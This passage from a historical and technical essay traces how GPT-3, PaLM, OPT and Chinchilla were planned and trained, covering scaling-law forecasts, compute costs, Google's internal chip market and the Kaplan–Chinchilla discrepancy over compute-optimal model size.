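Kaplan and colleagues found that two of their own formulas eventually contradict each other because the amount of training text grows slowly in compute-efficient training, roughly as C^0.26, where C is compute. With that much text, the text formula allows the loss to fall only about as fast as C^−0.03. The compute formula predicts a faster fall, as C^−0.05, so it must eventually predict a lower loss than the text formula allows.

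Kaplan and colleagues estimated where the lines cross. GPT-3 came quite close on every measure:

| | Estimated crossing point | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | 10,000 | 3,640 |
| Parameters | 1 trillion | 175 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 300 billion |
| Loss (nats per token) | 1.7 | 1.73 (forecast) |

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" described the point where its laws would contradict each other as still many orders of magnitude away. It was about three orders of magnitude beyond the paper's largest models, which would have taken about 14 petaflop/s-days each on its usual training schedule. But the estimate had a tenfold margin of error, so the laws could have failed at 1,000 petaflop/s-days, little more than a quarter of GPT-3's compute budget. OpenAI was therefore planning a run in the range where its own researchers thought the trend might end.

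"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also made a bolder conjecture, that the crossing might mark the point where a model has extracted all the reliable information in written language, leaving only the unpredictability of text itself. If so, GPT-3 would have been nearly as good at prediction as any transformer could be. Later and much larger runs did not support this, but in early 2020 nobody had trained a model large enough to rule it out.

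### The forecast and the result

The fit printed in the GPT-3 paper is

loss ≈ 2.57 × C^−0.048

with C in petaflop/s-days. For GPT-3, 3,640 raised to the power −0.048 is 0.675, and multiplying by 2.57 gives a loss of 1.73. The January formula, which one can rewrite as 2.66 × C^−0.050, gives 1.76. January's is the better evidence of foresight, because OpenAI published it four months before announcing GPT-3. The two fits used different collections of text, though, so part of their agreement may be luck.

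Brown and colleagues plot the measured loss but give no number to compare with the forecast of 1.73. The forecast was still good, because when they extended the trend by two more orders of magnitude of compute, they saw "only a slight (if any) departure" from the power law. Elsewhere in the paper, they say there may be a slight bend.

The same formula shows how little the loss moves:

| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss from the formula | Perplexity |
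|---|---|---|
| 36.4 | 2.16 | 8.7 |
| 364 | 1.94 | 6.9 |
| 3,640 (GPT-3) | 1.73 | 5.7 |
| 36,400 | 1.55 | 4.7 |

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 10%. The hundredfold increase from the first row, which is roughly GPT-2's scale, to GPT-3 lowers it by 20%. Halving the loss would take nearly two million times the compute. GPT-3's actual loss was 1.73 nats, about a quarter lower than GPT-2's, which was about 2.3. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which he began in 2020, says that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the 3.3 is in bits.

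Kaplan and colleagues partly explained why anyone would pay a hundred times as much for that reduction in loss. Only the avoidable part of the loss measures what a model still has to learn. As an illustration, if 1 nat of the loss were unavoidable, increasing training compute from 364 to 3,640 petaflop/s-days would remove over a fifth of the avoidable part.

Gwern adds that the errors that matter most to a reader barely affect the average loss. If a model chooses between "he" and "she" at random when referring to Janelle, readers will notice the mistakes, but always getting the pronoun right would lower its average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. He argues that as a model gets better, the remaining improvements must increasingly come from tracking facts, causes and people's intentions. This made it reasonable to expect small reductions in loss to be useful. But OpenAI couldn't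 tell from this which abilities they would bring, and Gwern knew of nobody who had made a quantitative prediction that those abilities would appear at that size.

### The run, its price and the people who chose it

The training text included web pages collected up to 2019, so the final dataset cannot have been ready much before the end of that year. Besides GPT-3's seven smaller versions, the team trained six tiny models to extend its graph of the loss. If the team trained the smaller versions first, the 13-billion-parameter model would have given it a useful check using a fourteenth of the final model's compute. But the paper doesn't date the runs, so it cannot show whether the team used the smaller models to decide to train the largest or only to compare with it.

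OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia V100 chips in part of the Microsoft cluster. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" doesn't say how many chips it used. If each chip sustained 30 trillion operations a second, about a quarter of its rated peak, the run needed 2.9 million chip-hours. That would have taken about four months on a thousand chips, or twelve days on ten thousand.

The same arithmetic explains much of the disagreement about the price. At $1.50 per chip-hour, a low rate for a large customer, the final run would have cost about $4.4 million. At $3, close to the list price for renting a V100 at the time, it would have cost $8.7 million. Gwern's figure of about $5 million is an estimate of this kind. Big Technology calls GPT-3 a project "costing tens of millions of dollars". Both figures could be right if the larger one includes salaries, failed attempts, preliminary experiments and the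 cluster's idle time. The seven smaller models alone would not explain the difference, since they add only 14% to the compute. OpenAI has not published what it spent.

Money was probably not the main constraint, since even the higher estimates of GPT-3's cost come to a few percent of Microsoft's investment. But Big Technology reports that OpenAI gave Amodei 50–60% of the company's compute for the project, which left everyone else to share the rest. OpenAI kept other large projects going, and released Jukebox, a model that generates music, a few weeks before GPT-3. Still, if GPT-3 had disappointed, the largest loss would have been the work other teams could have done with those chips.

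The shortage of machines probably helps explain why OpenAI never repeated the run after finding the bug that had left test passages in the training data. With a billion-dollar investor, the company could afford the few million dollars a second run would have cost, but the run would have taken the same large share of the machines again to fix a problem that mostly affected how the team could report its scores.

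The GPT-3 paper credits the pretraining experiments to Amodei, who led the research, and to Tom Brown, Ben Mann and Nick Ryder. The acknowledgments also thank David Luan for "initial support in scaling up this project". None of this shows who approved the project's share of compute. Big Technology attributes that decision to OpenAI as a whole, and says that Amodei did not control hiring, releases or how the company presented itself. The paper doesn't name anyone who wanted a smaller model, but scientific papers rarely record such disagreements. So Amodei's team chose the design, OpenAI's leaders allocated the machines, and Nadella supplied them.

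Jack Clark, who worked with Amodei at OpenAI, told Big Technology that Amodei "looked at this technology and assumed it would work". Amodei told Patel that in 2019 he had given even odds. In context, these were the odds that scaling would lead to extremely powerful AI, which he now puts at 90% within ten years, not the odds that GPT-3 would have a lower loss than GPT-2. Given the scaling laws his team had measured, he must have thought a lower loss much more likely than not. This reading also makes the two recollections easier to reconcile, because a person can plan for an outcome as though it will happen while giving it only an even chance.

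### A bold bet, a limited loss or a race

Gwern describes GPT-3 as a bet on an idea that almost everyone else had neglected. The method was old by the field's standards and any large technology company could afford the compute, but he thinks the others lacked conviction. He compares OpenAI to a startup that believes it knows an important secret. GPT-3 surprised him, because he had expected OpenAI to stop nearer 100 billion parameters and other companies' results had led him to think that the curves were starting to bend. On October 26, 2020, five months after the paper, he still knew of no dense model besides GPT-3 that was larger than Microsoft's, which had 17 billion parameters.

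He also argues that OpenAI had little to regret if its bet on scale failed. It could not match DeepMind's staff or Google's money, so copying DeepMind's approach would have left it unimportant anyway. This is a persuasive reason to bet on scale, but it doesn't do much to justify staking so much on one run. OpenAI could have trained a model of 20 or 50 billion parameters first.

The run can also be seen as a limited risk taken in steps, and the figures largely support that view. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, but only ten times as many as the largest dense model anyone had trained before it. It used 9.5 times the compute of Google's 11-billion-parameter T5 and, by Gwern's comparison, only about twice that of AlphaGo Zero, the Go program DeepMind had trained in 2017. OpenAI could also have stopped the run early. Kaplan and colleagues had found that the early part of a training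 curve roughly predicts the rest, so if the training loss had been well above the forecast, the team would have known long before spending the whole budget. It is unknown whether anyone had agreed in advance when to stop.

The weakness of this account is that the steps were not evenly spaced. OpenAI's published formulas came from models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Other companies had trained larger models, but these were poor guides to how OpenAI's own would behave. A commenter in *Are we in an AI overhang*, an online discussion from 2020, asked whether engineers might learn to train a trillion-parameter model only after training one of 100 billion. If so, jumping a hundredfold is riskier than it looks from a smooth curve, which describes only runs that succeed and leaves out problems such as a crash that nobody can diagnose or a network too slow to keep the chips busy. OpenAI had dealt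 with such problems on Dota 2 but never on a language model of this size.

The journalist Karen Hao focuses on ambition and competition. According to The Nation (2025), her book *Empire of AI* (2025) identifies "the pursuit of scale" as what is wrong with OpenAI and the industry that followed it. Wink (2025), in an essay also called *Empire of AI*, writes that Altman argued for this pursuit by saying that if OpenAI did not race towards superintelligence, Google or another incumbent would, or China would. In Wink's summary of the book, OpenAI started that race itself, and nobody else could have done so at the time.

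The order of events partly supports her. OpenAI committed to spending billions in March 2019 and took Microsoft's money in July, before it had published any scaling law for language models. Scott's email shows that fear of Google mattered a great deal to Microsoft. But if Gwern is right that no rival had built a model larger than 17 billion parameters by the following October, then the claim that someone else was about to train a giant model was weak in 2020, though it may have become more accurate later.

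But Scott's reasons were Microsoft's, and they don't explain why Amodei's team chose 175 billion parameters. The scaling laws explain that choice better, since according to the paper they guided it, and their forecast came true. Without the laws, OpenAI might well have built a large model anyway, but it would have had much less reason to expect the loss the model reached.

Hao also counts harms that an estimate of OpenAI's own risk leaves out. The Nation describes her reporting on communities in Chile and Uruguay that oppose data centers because they fear for their land and drinking water, and on a worker in Kenya who earned a couple of dollars an hour filtering violent text from ChatGPT. These harms come mostly from the industry that grew up after GPT-3, rather than from a single run on part of one cluster. Still, they show the limits of calling the decision a small risk. OpenAI and Microsoft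 would bear nearly all the losses from a failed run, but a successful one would give every large company a reason to build something bigger, which would harm some people who had no say in the decision.

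## 2020–2022: why Google waited, and how it came to train PaLM

While OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3, David Luan, who ran its engineering, woke up every day worried that Google would finish first. He explained why in *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a 2024 Latent Space podcast interview. Google had far more computing power than OpenAI, and its researchers had invented the transformer in 2017. Yet Google Research, which included the Google Brain lab, announced no dense language model larger than GPT-3 until PaLM in April 2022, nearly two years after the GPT-3 paper.

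### A 5-billion-parameter model in 2018

Google had already trained a larger language model than GPT-2 before OpenAI announced GPT-2. The usual way to train on many chips is to give each one a full copy of the model and a different slice of the text, then add up the resulting corrections. This stops working when the model no longer fits in a chip's memory. In November 2018, Shazeer, Cheng and colleagues published *Mesh-TensorFlow*, which described software that could also split the model, so that each chip held only part of every large layer. They used it on 512 cores of Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Their largest language model had 4.9 billion parameters, more than three times as many as GPT-2, and took 13 hours to train.

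The cluster sustained about 6 petaflop/s, so the run took a little over 3 petaflop/s-days, less than a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. Noam Shazeer, who had also helped to invent the transformer, wanted to go much further. In his *Hot Chips Keynote* (2025), he again showed the slides he had used in 2018 to argue for this. They compare articles about Abraham Lincoln written by two models trained on Wikipedia without its real Lincoln article. In the article from the model with 33 million parameters, Lincoln is an "American voodoo activist". The article from the model with 5 billion parameters describes him as a lawyer and president who was assassinated in 1865, but wrongly makes him the 19th president and gives his birthplace as Newark.

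Another slide shows what the next step would take, using the same formula of six operations per parameter per token. Training a billion parameters on a billion tokens would take a day on one TPU, rented at $1.35 an hour. Training a hundred billion parameters on a hundred billion tokens would take ten thousand times as much computation, or a week on a machine capable of 10^17 operations a second. The next slide reads "So build a supercomputer".

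At the rental price on the slide, the larger run would have cost about $324,000. That estimate is surely too low, since it leaves out failed attempts and assumes that each of thousands of linked chips would stay as busy as a chip working alone. But the plan, two years before GPT-3, was for a model more than half its size, with about a fifth of its training compute. Shazeer chose these slides with hindsight, and the next one reads "I Told You So". Still, the Mesh-TensorFlow paper confirms that the 5-billion-parameter model existed in 2018, and Luan remembers hearing about a talk in which Shazeer said he wanted a trillion parameters.

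But the case was incomplete, because nobody had yet shown that a much larger model could pick up tasks from its prompt. Shazeer and colleagues had tested their large language model only on how well it predicted text, and the plan in the slides was to pretrain a model and then fine-tune it for each task, as OpenAI had done with GPT-1.

### The Brain Credit Marketplace

Luan later moved to Google, where he led the work on large language models for about a year and helped to lead Brain. He told Latent Space that he then understood why Google had not overtaken OpenAI. Brain gave its researchers credits to spend on chips in an internal market called the Brain Credit Marketplace. Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie, two former Google researchers, described the same system in a Bloomberg report carried by The Star as *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026). They said chip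 prices moved with demand, much like prices on a stock market.

Such a market makes it hard to assemble one large run. Suppose a hundred researchers hold equal credits and share 10,000 chips. If they all spend their credits, each gets 100 chips, enough for a respectable experiment. Someone who wants 2,000 chips needs the credits of twenty people, so they have to persuade nineteen colleagues to give up their own experiments. Luan put the number of colleagues needed for a giant job at "like 19 or 20".

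The group also has to keep sharing credits for weeks. Goldie recalled that teammates pooled their credits and used those of people who were asleep or on vacation. That works for a job that can end by morning, but a large pretraining run needs the same chips day and night. If the other eighty researchers spend all their saved credits before a conference deadline, the price of chips rises and the group can afford fewer of them in the middle of its run.

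Each contributor gives up a paper of their own for a place on a long list of authors. A researcher who refuses can probably still use the finished model. So the run may never happen even if all hundred researchers think it is a good idea, because each of them does better by letting the others contribute.

Luan said a research leader's job is to move resources toward what is working and wind down what is not. He said Google lacked this habit, and that OpenAI would have lost if Google had given Shazeer half of its TPUs. OpenAI did roughly what he recommends when it reportedly gave Amodei's team more than half of its compute.

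This kind of market suits a lab that doesn't know which ideas will work. Shazeer told Patel, in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, that an idea which seems certain to a brilliant researcher has about a 2% chance of working. At those odds, a lab should try many ideas that each need few resources, and Brain's researchers had produced the transformer in small groups. Central control also has drawbacks. Dai told Bloomberg that in 2024, after Google had merged Brain with DeepMind, a large training run led the company to pause some research projects for about a quarter, and that some people abandoned their work as a result.

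Dai and Goldie confirm how the market worked, but only Luan says that Google lost the lead because of it. He worked at Brain only after GPT-3 was finished, probably in 2021, since he founded his next company, Adept, in January 2022. He also attributes OpenAI's success to the focus he had helped bring to it. And Google did train some expensive language models under this system.

### Meena and the memo

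One of these was Meena, a chatbot that Daniel De Freitas, a YouTube engineer, had begun as a side project. Shazeer later said that De Freitas recruited "an army of 20% helpers", meaning colleagues who worked on it during the time Google let them spend outside their main jobs. In January 2020, Google said Meena had 1.7 times the capacity of GPT-2 and had been trained on 8.5 times as much data. Its training data consisted of 40 billion words of public social media conversations.

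Meena took a surprising amount of compute, more than 14 times GPT-2's according to *Google Gemini Eats The World* (2023), by the chip analyst Dylan Patel and Nishball. GPT-2 took tens of petaflop/s-days, so by that estimate Meena took between a few hundred and a little over a thousand. The Meena paper reports 30 days of training on 2,048 TPU cores, which suggests the upper end of that range. Google rated a cluster of that size at more than 100 petaflop/s. At a third of that speed, it would have done about 1,000 petaflop/s-days in 30 days, more than a quarter of GPT-3's total. Patel and Nishball also write that GPT-3 used over 4,000 times as much compute as Meena, but that cannot be right if their first figure is.

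T5, Google's 11-billion-parameter model of 2019, took nearly 400 petaflop/s-days of compute to train. Google's researchers could therefore do training runs between a tenth and a third as large as GPT-3's before GPT-3 existed. But they used Meena's compute to train a fairly small model on the same conversations many times.

After Meena, Shazeer wrote an internal memo called "MEENA Eats The World". According to Patel and Nishball, he predicted that language models would enter people's lives in many ways and account for most of the world's computing. They say key decision makers mostly ignored the memo or even laughed at it. They don't name a source, and Google has not published the memo, so it is unclear whether Shazeer also asked for a particular training run. If he made only the general prediction, his managers could have agreed with him without having a specific run to approve.

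Yi Tay, who joined Google at the end of 2019 and later contributed to PaLM, suggests another reason why few colleagues would have given up their chips. In Latent Space's *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame*, he recalled that much of the research around him consisted of fine-tuning models such as T5 and BERT, and that learning from examples in the prompt became a research topic only with GPT-3. A team that plans to fine-tune a model wants one it can afford to retrain and run, such as BERT. A model of 100 billion parameters would have been too expensive and impractical for most such teams. GPT-3 showed that a single copy of a large model could do everyone's task from a prompt, which makes such a model worth sharing.

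This probably mattered as much as the credits did. By December 2021, a Google researcher with an idea could use quite a lot of compute. Over the holidays, Tay used his own share to start training UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, and he agreed with his interviewer that he had accidentally left it running for a month. UL2 was larger than any dense model announced before GPT-3.

### What Jeff Dean says

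Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research in these years, already believed that larger networks work better. For his undergraduate thesis in 1990, he compared two ways of training a neural network on 32 processors. About two decades later, his team at Brain used 16,000 processor cores to train a network on images from YouTube. Dean told Patel that the network was probably 50 times larger than any before it, and that it beat the best previous result on a hard image recognition test by a relative 60%. He concluded that Google should keep scaling up.

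In 2026 an interviewer asked Dean about Luan's explanation. Dean said he would "somewhat agree", according to Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, and that he had written in a one-page memo that "we were being stupid by fragmenting our resources". Google Research had separate teams working on language models and on models that handle both images and text. DeepMind, the London lab that Google had bought, was also working on both. Dean proposed combining the people and the chips to build a single model, which became Gemini.

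Dean's memo supports Luan less directly than it first appears to, because Dean was complaining about divisions between large teams, while Luan was describing a market among individuals. Dean also probably wrote it around the time of PaLM's announcement or later, after Google had trained PaLM under the divided system. He gives DeepMind's Chinchilla and Flamingo as examples of the separate efforts, and DeepMind published both in the spring of 2022.

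Dean doesn't explain in the interview why he didn't pool the chips sooner. He ran the research organization and believed in scale, so if pooling was an obvious improvement, he was better placed than almost anyone to do it in 2019. He may have valued the freedom that the market gave researchers, or thought that Google could reach scale with less computation. Google was putting a lot of effort into sparse models, which use only a few of their parameters on each token. Shazeer had introduced a design of this kind in 2016, and summarized it as "more parameters" and "not more computation". Anyone who expected that approach to win would have considered a giant dense model wasteful.

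### Fear for the company's reputation

Other former employees attributed Google's delay to caution. In a 2023 Wall Street Journal report, carried by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, they said executives worried that a public demonstration could hurt the company's reputation and its search advertising business. Search advertising brought in most of the nearly $283 billion in 2022 revenue at Google's parent, Alphabet. Google's staff also remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had goaded into praising Hitler in 2016.

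The Meena team asked to release its chatbot in a limited form. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until 2020, said Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's safety and fairness principles. De Freitas and Shazeer also tried to get the chatbot into Google Assistant. They left in late 2021 to found their own company, although Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, had personally asked them to stay.

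All of these refusals were about releasing models. Google kept training them, and Meena's successor, LaMDA, received more data and compute and grew to 137 billion parameters. Fear for its reputation therefore explains fairly well why Google had no public chatbot when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but it does not explain well why Google had no giant model in 2020. It may have contributed indirectly, because a team that cannot release its work brings in no customers, and without customers it is harder to argue for more chips.

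Google probably waited because the run needed many people's agreement, and few of them had a use for the result until GPT-3 appeared.

### PaLM's purpose and design

PaLM's developers said they wanted to learn how scale affects few-shot learning, the ability OpenAI had demonstrated with GPT-3. In Google's announcement of the model, *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (2022), Narang and Chowdhery wrote that much remained to be understood about the abilities that emerge as models grow.

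The second motive was to test Pathways, a new system for running one job across a very large number of chips. Google had announced Pathways in 2021 as a step toward a single model that could handle thousands or millions of tasks. Google groups its TPU chips into pods, with fast links inside each pod and slower ones between pods. It had trained LaMDA on a single pod, but for PaLM, Pathways joined two pods with a total of 6,144 TPU v4 chips, the largest group of TPUs anyone had used for training. Each pod held a complete copy of the model, divided among its chips, and processed half of each batch of text. The pods then exchanged the corrections they had computed to keep the two copies identical.

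This second purpose made the run less of a gamble. If PaLM had turned out no better than GPT-3, Google would still have had a working system for the next model. The developers also avoided other risks by choosing what Narang and Chowdhery called a "well-established recipe", a dense transformer much like GPT-3. Their one notable change let the chips compute two parts of each layer at the same time.

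The team trained models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The largest read 780 billion tokens, so its training compute was

6 × (540 × 10^9) × (780 × 10^9) ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 operations

Training the largest PaLM took about 29,200 petaflop/s-days of compute, eight times as much as GPT-3. The 62-billion-parameter version alone took nearly as much as GPT-3 had. The largest PaLM had 3.1 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and was trained on 2.6 times as many tokens. Kaplan and colleagues' published rule would have put more of the increase into size, with about 4.6 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. Even so, DeepMind had reported a week before PaLM was announced that models like it were far too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Two labs with the same parent company had reached very different designs at the same time, which illustrates Dean's complaint well.

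PaLM's training compute also passed roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days, the point where Kaplan and colleagues had expected their formulas to break down. PaLM's average score on 58 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, still rose steadily with the logarithm of the model's size. Narang and Chowdhery took this as a sign that the gains from scale had not leveled off, although scores on some individual tasks jumped abruptly.

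### What the run cost

The PaLM paper reports that the useful work of training ran at 46.2% of the chips' rated speed. Google's announcement gives 57.8%, which also counts work the chips repeated. To save memory, they discarded some intermediate results and recalculated them when needed.

A TPU v4 is rated at 275 trillion operations a second. At 46.2% of that speed, 6,144 of them would finish the run in about 38 days. The team actually used both pods for 1,200 hours and one pod for another 336 hours, a total of 8.4 million chip-hours, which is about 50% more than calculated. According to the paper, the total includes downtime and repeated steps.

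At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the rates applied earlier to GPT-3, the final run would have cost between $13 million and $25 million. Alphabet's revenue in 2022 averaged more than that per hour. The estimate also overstates what Google spent, because Google makes its own chips. As with GPT-3, the main sacrifice was the other work the chips could have done, which at Google could include jobs for paying cloud customers. Google has not published what share of its computing power PaLM used.

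### Twenty unexplained spikes

The greatest danger to the run was a series of sudden spikes in the loss, which nobody had predicted. They occurred about twenty times during the training of the largest model, at irregular intervals and sometimes late in the run, even though the team was using a standard safeguard that limits the size of each correction. Training the two smaller models had produced no such spikes.

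The engineers found by trial that they could prevent a spike from recurring at the same place by restarting from a copy of the model saved about 100 steps before it and skipping the next 200 to 500 batches of text. To test whether those batches contained bad text, the team fed them to the model starting from a different saved copy, and no spike appeared. The researchers concluded that a spike occurred only when a particular batch coincided with a particular state of the model, but they could not explain why the combination caused it. They wrote that the largest model was too expensive to train for them to work out a more principled solution.

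Shazeer told Patel that experiments at the largest scale are always "N = 1 experiments", in which people look at a single run and try to work out why it is or isn't working. To find out why PaLM's run behaved as it did, the team would have had to repeat it under different conditions, and no one would fund that.

The repairs took little computation. Twenty restarts of 100 steps each came to 2,000 of the run's 255,000 steps, less than 1%, plus whatever steps passed before someone noticed each spike. But the team could not have known this beforehand, since scaling laws don't cover such failures and even the 62-billion-parameter model had shown no sign of them.

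### Who approved PaLM

Google's announcement does not identify who decided to train PaLM. In it, Narang and Chowdhery thank five advisers to the project: Noah Fiedel, Slav Petrov, Jeff Dean, Douglas Eck and Kathy Meier-Hellstern. Dean is the most likely sponsor, because he was the most senior of the five and Pathways was his vision, but being an adviser does not necessarily mean that he assigned the chips. The PaLM paper has 67 authors, more than twice as many as the GPT-3 paper. They include Shazeer and Luan, who had both left Google before the announcement, and Rewon Child, who also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper.

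Luan's description of the market does not explain how the team got two whole pods. Tay offers a partial answer. He told Latent Space that some large projects at Google were run from the top "to some extent", while researchers started others with their own compute. PaLM was presumably one of the large projects, in which case its leaders would not have had to buy their chips credit by credit. Neither the announcement nor the paper records when Google made that exception, who objected, or what the smaller models had to achieve before the largest could start. Google also did not publish a forecast of PaLM's loss, as OpenAI's researchers had in effect done for GPT-3. No Google equivalent of Scott's email to Nadella has come to light.

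The two companies faced quite different odds:

| | GPT-3 | PaLM |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | 3,640 | 29,200 |
| Largest dense model announced earlier | 17 billion parameters | 530 billion parameters |
| Increase in parameters over that model | 10 times | 2% |
| Share of the lab's compute | 50–60%, reportedly | unpublished |
| Evidence that prompting a very large model works | hints from GPT-2 | GPT-3 and several successors |

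The 530-billion-parameter model was Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia had announced in October 2021. PaLM used about three times as much compute, which was a significant increase but a much smaller one than OpenAI had made. Google also risked far less of what it had, because its money came from other businesses and a failed PaLM would mainly have embarrassed some senior researchers.

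## 2021–2024: Chinchilla, GPT-4 and Llama 3, and the planning of runs from small models

After GPT-3, other labs built very large models of their own, and most of them kept to its recipe. The Israeli company AI21 Labs trained Jurassic-1, which was almost exactly GPT-3's size. DeepMind described a larger model, Gopher, in *Scaling Language Models* (2021). Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, described the model that Microsoft and Nvidia had trained together. The models grew, but the labs hardly changed the amount of text:

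| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |

Kaplan and colleagues had advised labs to spend most of their extra compute on model size, but Microsoft and Nvidia built a larger model than that advice implied. Their model used 2.7 times GPT-3's compute, and scaling GPT-3 up to that level by the published rule would have given about 360 billion parameters and 390 billion tokens. Habit, as well as the formula, probably influenced their choice.

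Meta copied GPT-3 most closely, with a 175-billion-parameter model called OPT-175B, and published the engineers' logbook. According to *OPT* (2022), the run used 992 GPUs, which at their best speed could have repeated GPT-3's training computation in 25 days. Meta's run took about two months because machines kept breaking. At least 35 times, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last saved copy. They replaced more than 100 servers and estimated that the run had also restarted automatically at least 70 times. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) counts over 40 interruptions in one two-week period. The loss also sometimes shot up, as it did with PaLM. Early on, the engineers found that a tighter limit on the size of each correction to the model helped.

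### Chinchilla's three methods

DeepMind's researchers asked whether these models were the right size. A lab usually knows its compute budget C in advance and has to divide it between parameters N and tokens D. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best division in three ways.

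One method the Chinchilla team used was to fix the size of a model and vary the length of its training. They trained each size four times, with the longest run 16 times as long as the shortest. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they noted which model had the lowest loss, then fitted a line through the results. The best model size and the best amount of training text both grew as C^0.50, where C is compute.

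The Chinchilla team also trained a range of model sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets, giving smaller models more text so that every run within a budget used the same compute. Loss plotted against size formed a U-shaped curve, because a model that is too small lacks the capacity to learn from all the text, and one that is too large is trained on too little of it. They fitted a parabola to each curve and took its lowest point as the best size for that budget. The best size grew as C^0.49, where C is the compute budget.

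Finally, they fitted a single formula to the results of all the runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that even a perfect predictor would have. The second term is the added loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the added loss from training on only D tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. DeepMind borrowed the shape of the formula from statistical theory but had to measure the exponents. For simple two-layer networks, theory gives an exponent of 0.5 for the size term, well above the 0.34 DeepMind found for transformers.

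The best split follows from the formula. With compute fixed, making a model 1% larger means giving it 1% less text. That lowers the second term by about α percent and raises the third by about β percent. At the best split these changes cancel, so

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

To keep this balance as compute grows, N must grow as C^(β/(α+β)), or about C^0.46, and D as C^0.54.

The three estimates of the exponent for model size, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, were all far below the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had published. The new estimates implied that labs should increase parameters and text together, using ten times the compute to train a model about three times as large on about three times as much text. By this reckoning, a model of GPT-3's size needed 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times what OpenAI had used.

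### Gopher against Chinchilla

Gopher had used about 5.8 × 10^23 operations, nearly twice GPT-3's total. DeepMind's methods implied that the best model for this budget would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. The team tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on roughly the same budget. Putting both designs into the published formula gives:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
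|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Unavoidable loss, E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss (nats per token) | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from training on too little text. By this formula, even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have had a loss of 1.94, no better than Chinchilla's.

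The small difference in loss came with a clear difference in test scores. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. A group of 73 forecasters had expected the best score by any model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%, and Gopher did better on only four of them. Chinchilla also needed much less computing power to run, because it had a quarter as many parameters.

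The comparison was not entirely fair, since DeepMind had also improved the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters to reduce errors, and had stored the parameters more precisely. In DeepMind's tests on smaller models, these changes alone lowered the loss. For a fairer test, DeepMind used identical settings and a budget of 10^21 operations. Kaplan and colleagues' rule gave a best size of 4.7 billion parameters for that budget, and DeepMind's gave 2.9 billion. DeepMind trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one had the lower loss.

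### Why the earlier advice was wrong

DeepMind blamed the learning rate schedule. Labs normally lower the learning rate over the course of a run, but Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model, so short runs ended before the rate had come down and their loss was higher than it could have been. The explanation was plausible, but DeepMind never tested whether this mistake was large enough to produce the wrong rule.

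Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler cause. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers and make up most of a tiny model but very little of a huge one. On Pearce and Song's estimate, a model with 1 million counted parameters has nearly 5 million embedding parameters, while a model with 100 million has only 22 million. A hundredfold increase in the counted parameters is therefore about a 21-fold increase in the total. Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves from DeepMind's formula, over the range of sizes in the 2020 paper, and left out the embeddings as that paper had. The exponent came out between 0.74 and 0.78. They then trained five very small real models and got 0.49 with all the parameters counted and 0.74 with the embeddings left out.

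Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, instead reproduced the original experiment and corrected it one step at a time, using more than 900 training runs. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for model size changed as follows:

| Setup | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Original method reproduced | 0.84 |
| Count the last layer's computation | 0.71 |
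| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The starting point is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.88 and then adjusted it for batch size. The last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into probabilities for each token, accounts for about 10% of the computation in the larger models but up to 90% in the smallest. The warm-up, a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens in the original setup, more than the smallest models should have seen in total. These models needed extra text to finish the warm-up, so the amount of text seemed to grow slowly as budgets rose.

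DeepMind's explanation accounted for very little of the gap. Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and Porian and colleagues reached 0.50 without lowering the learning rate during training.

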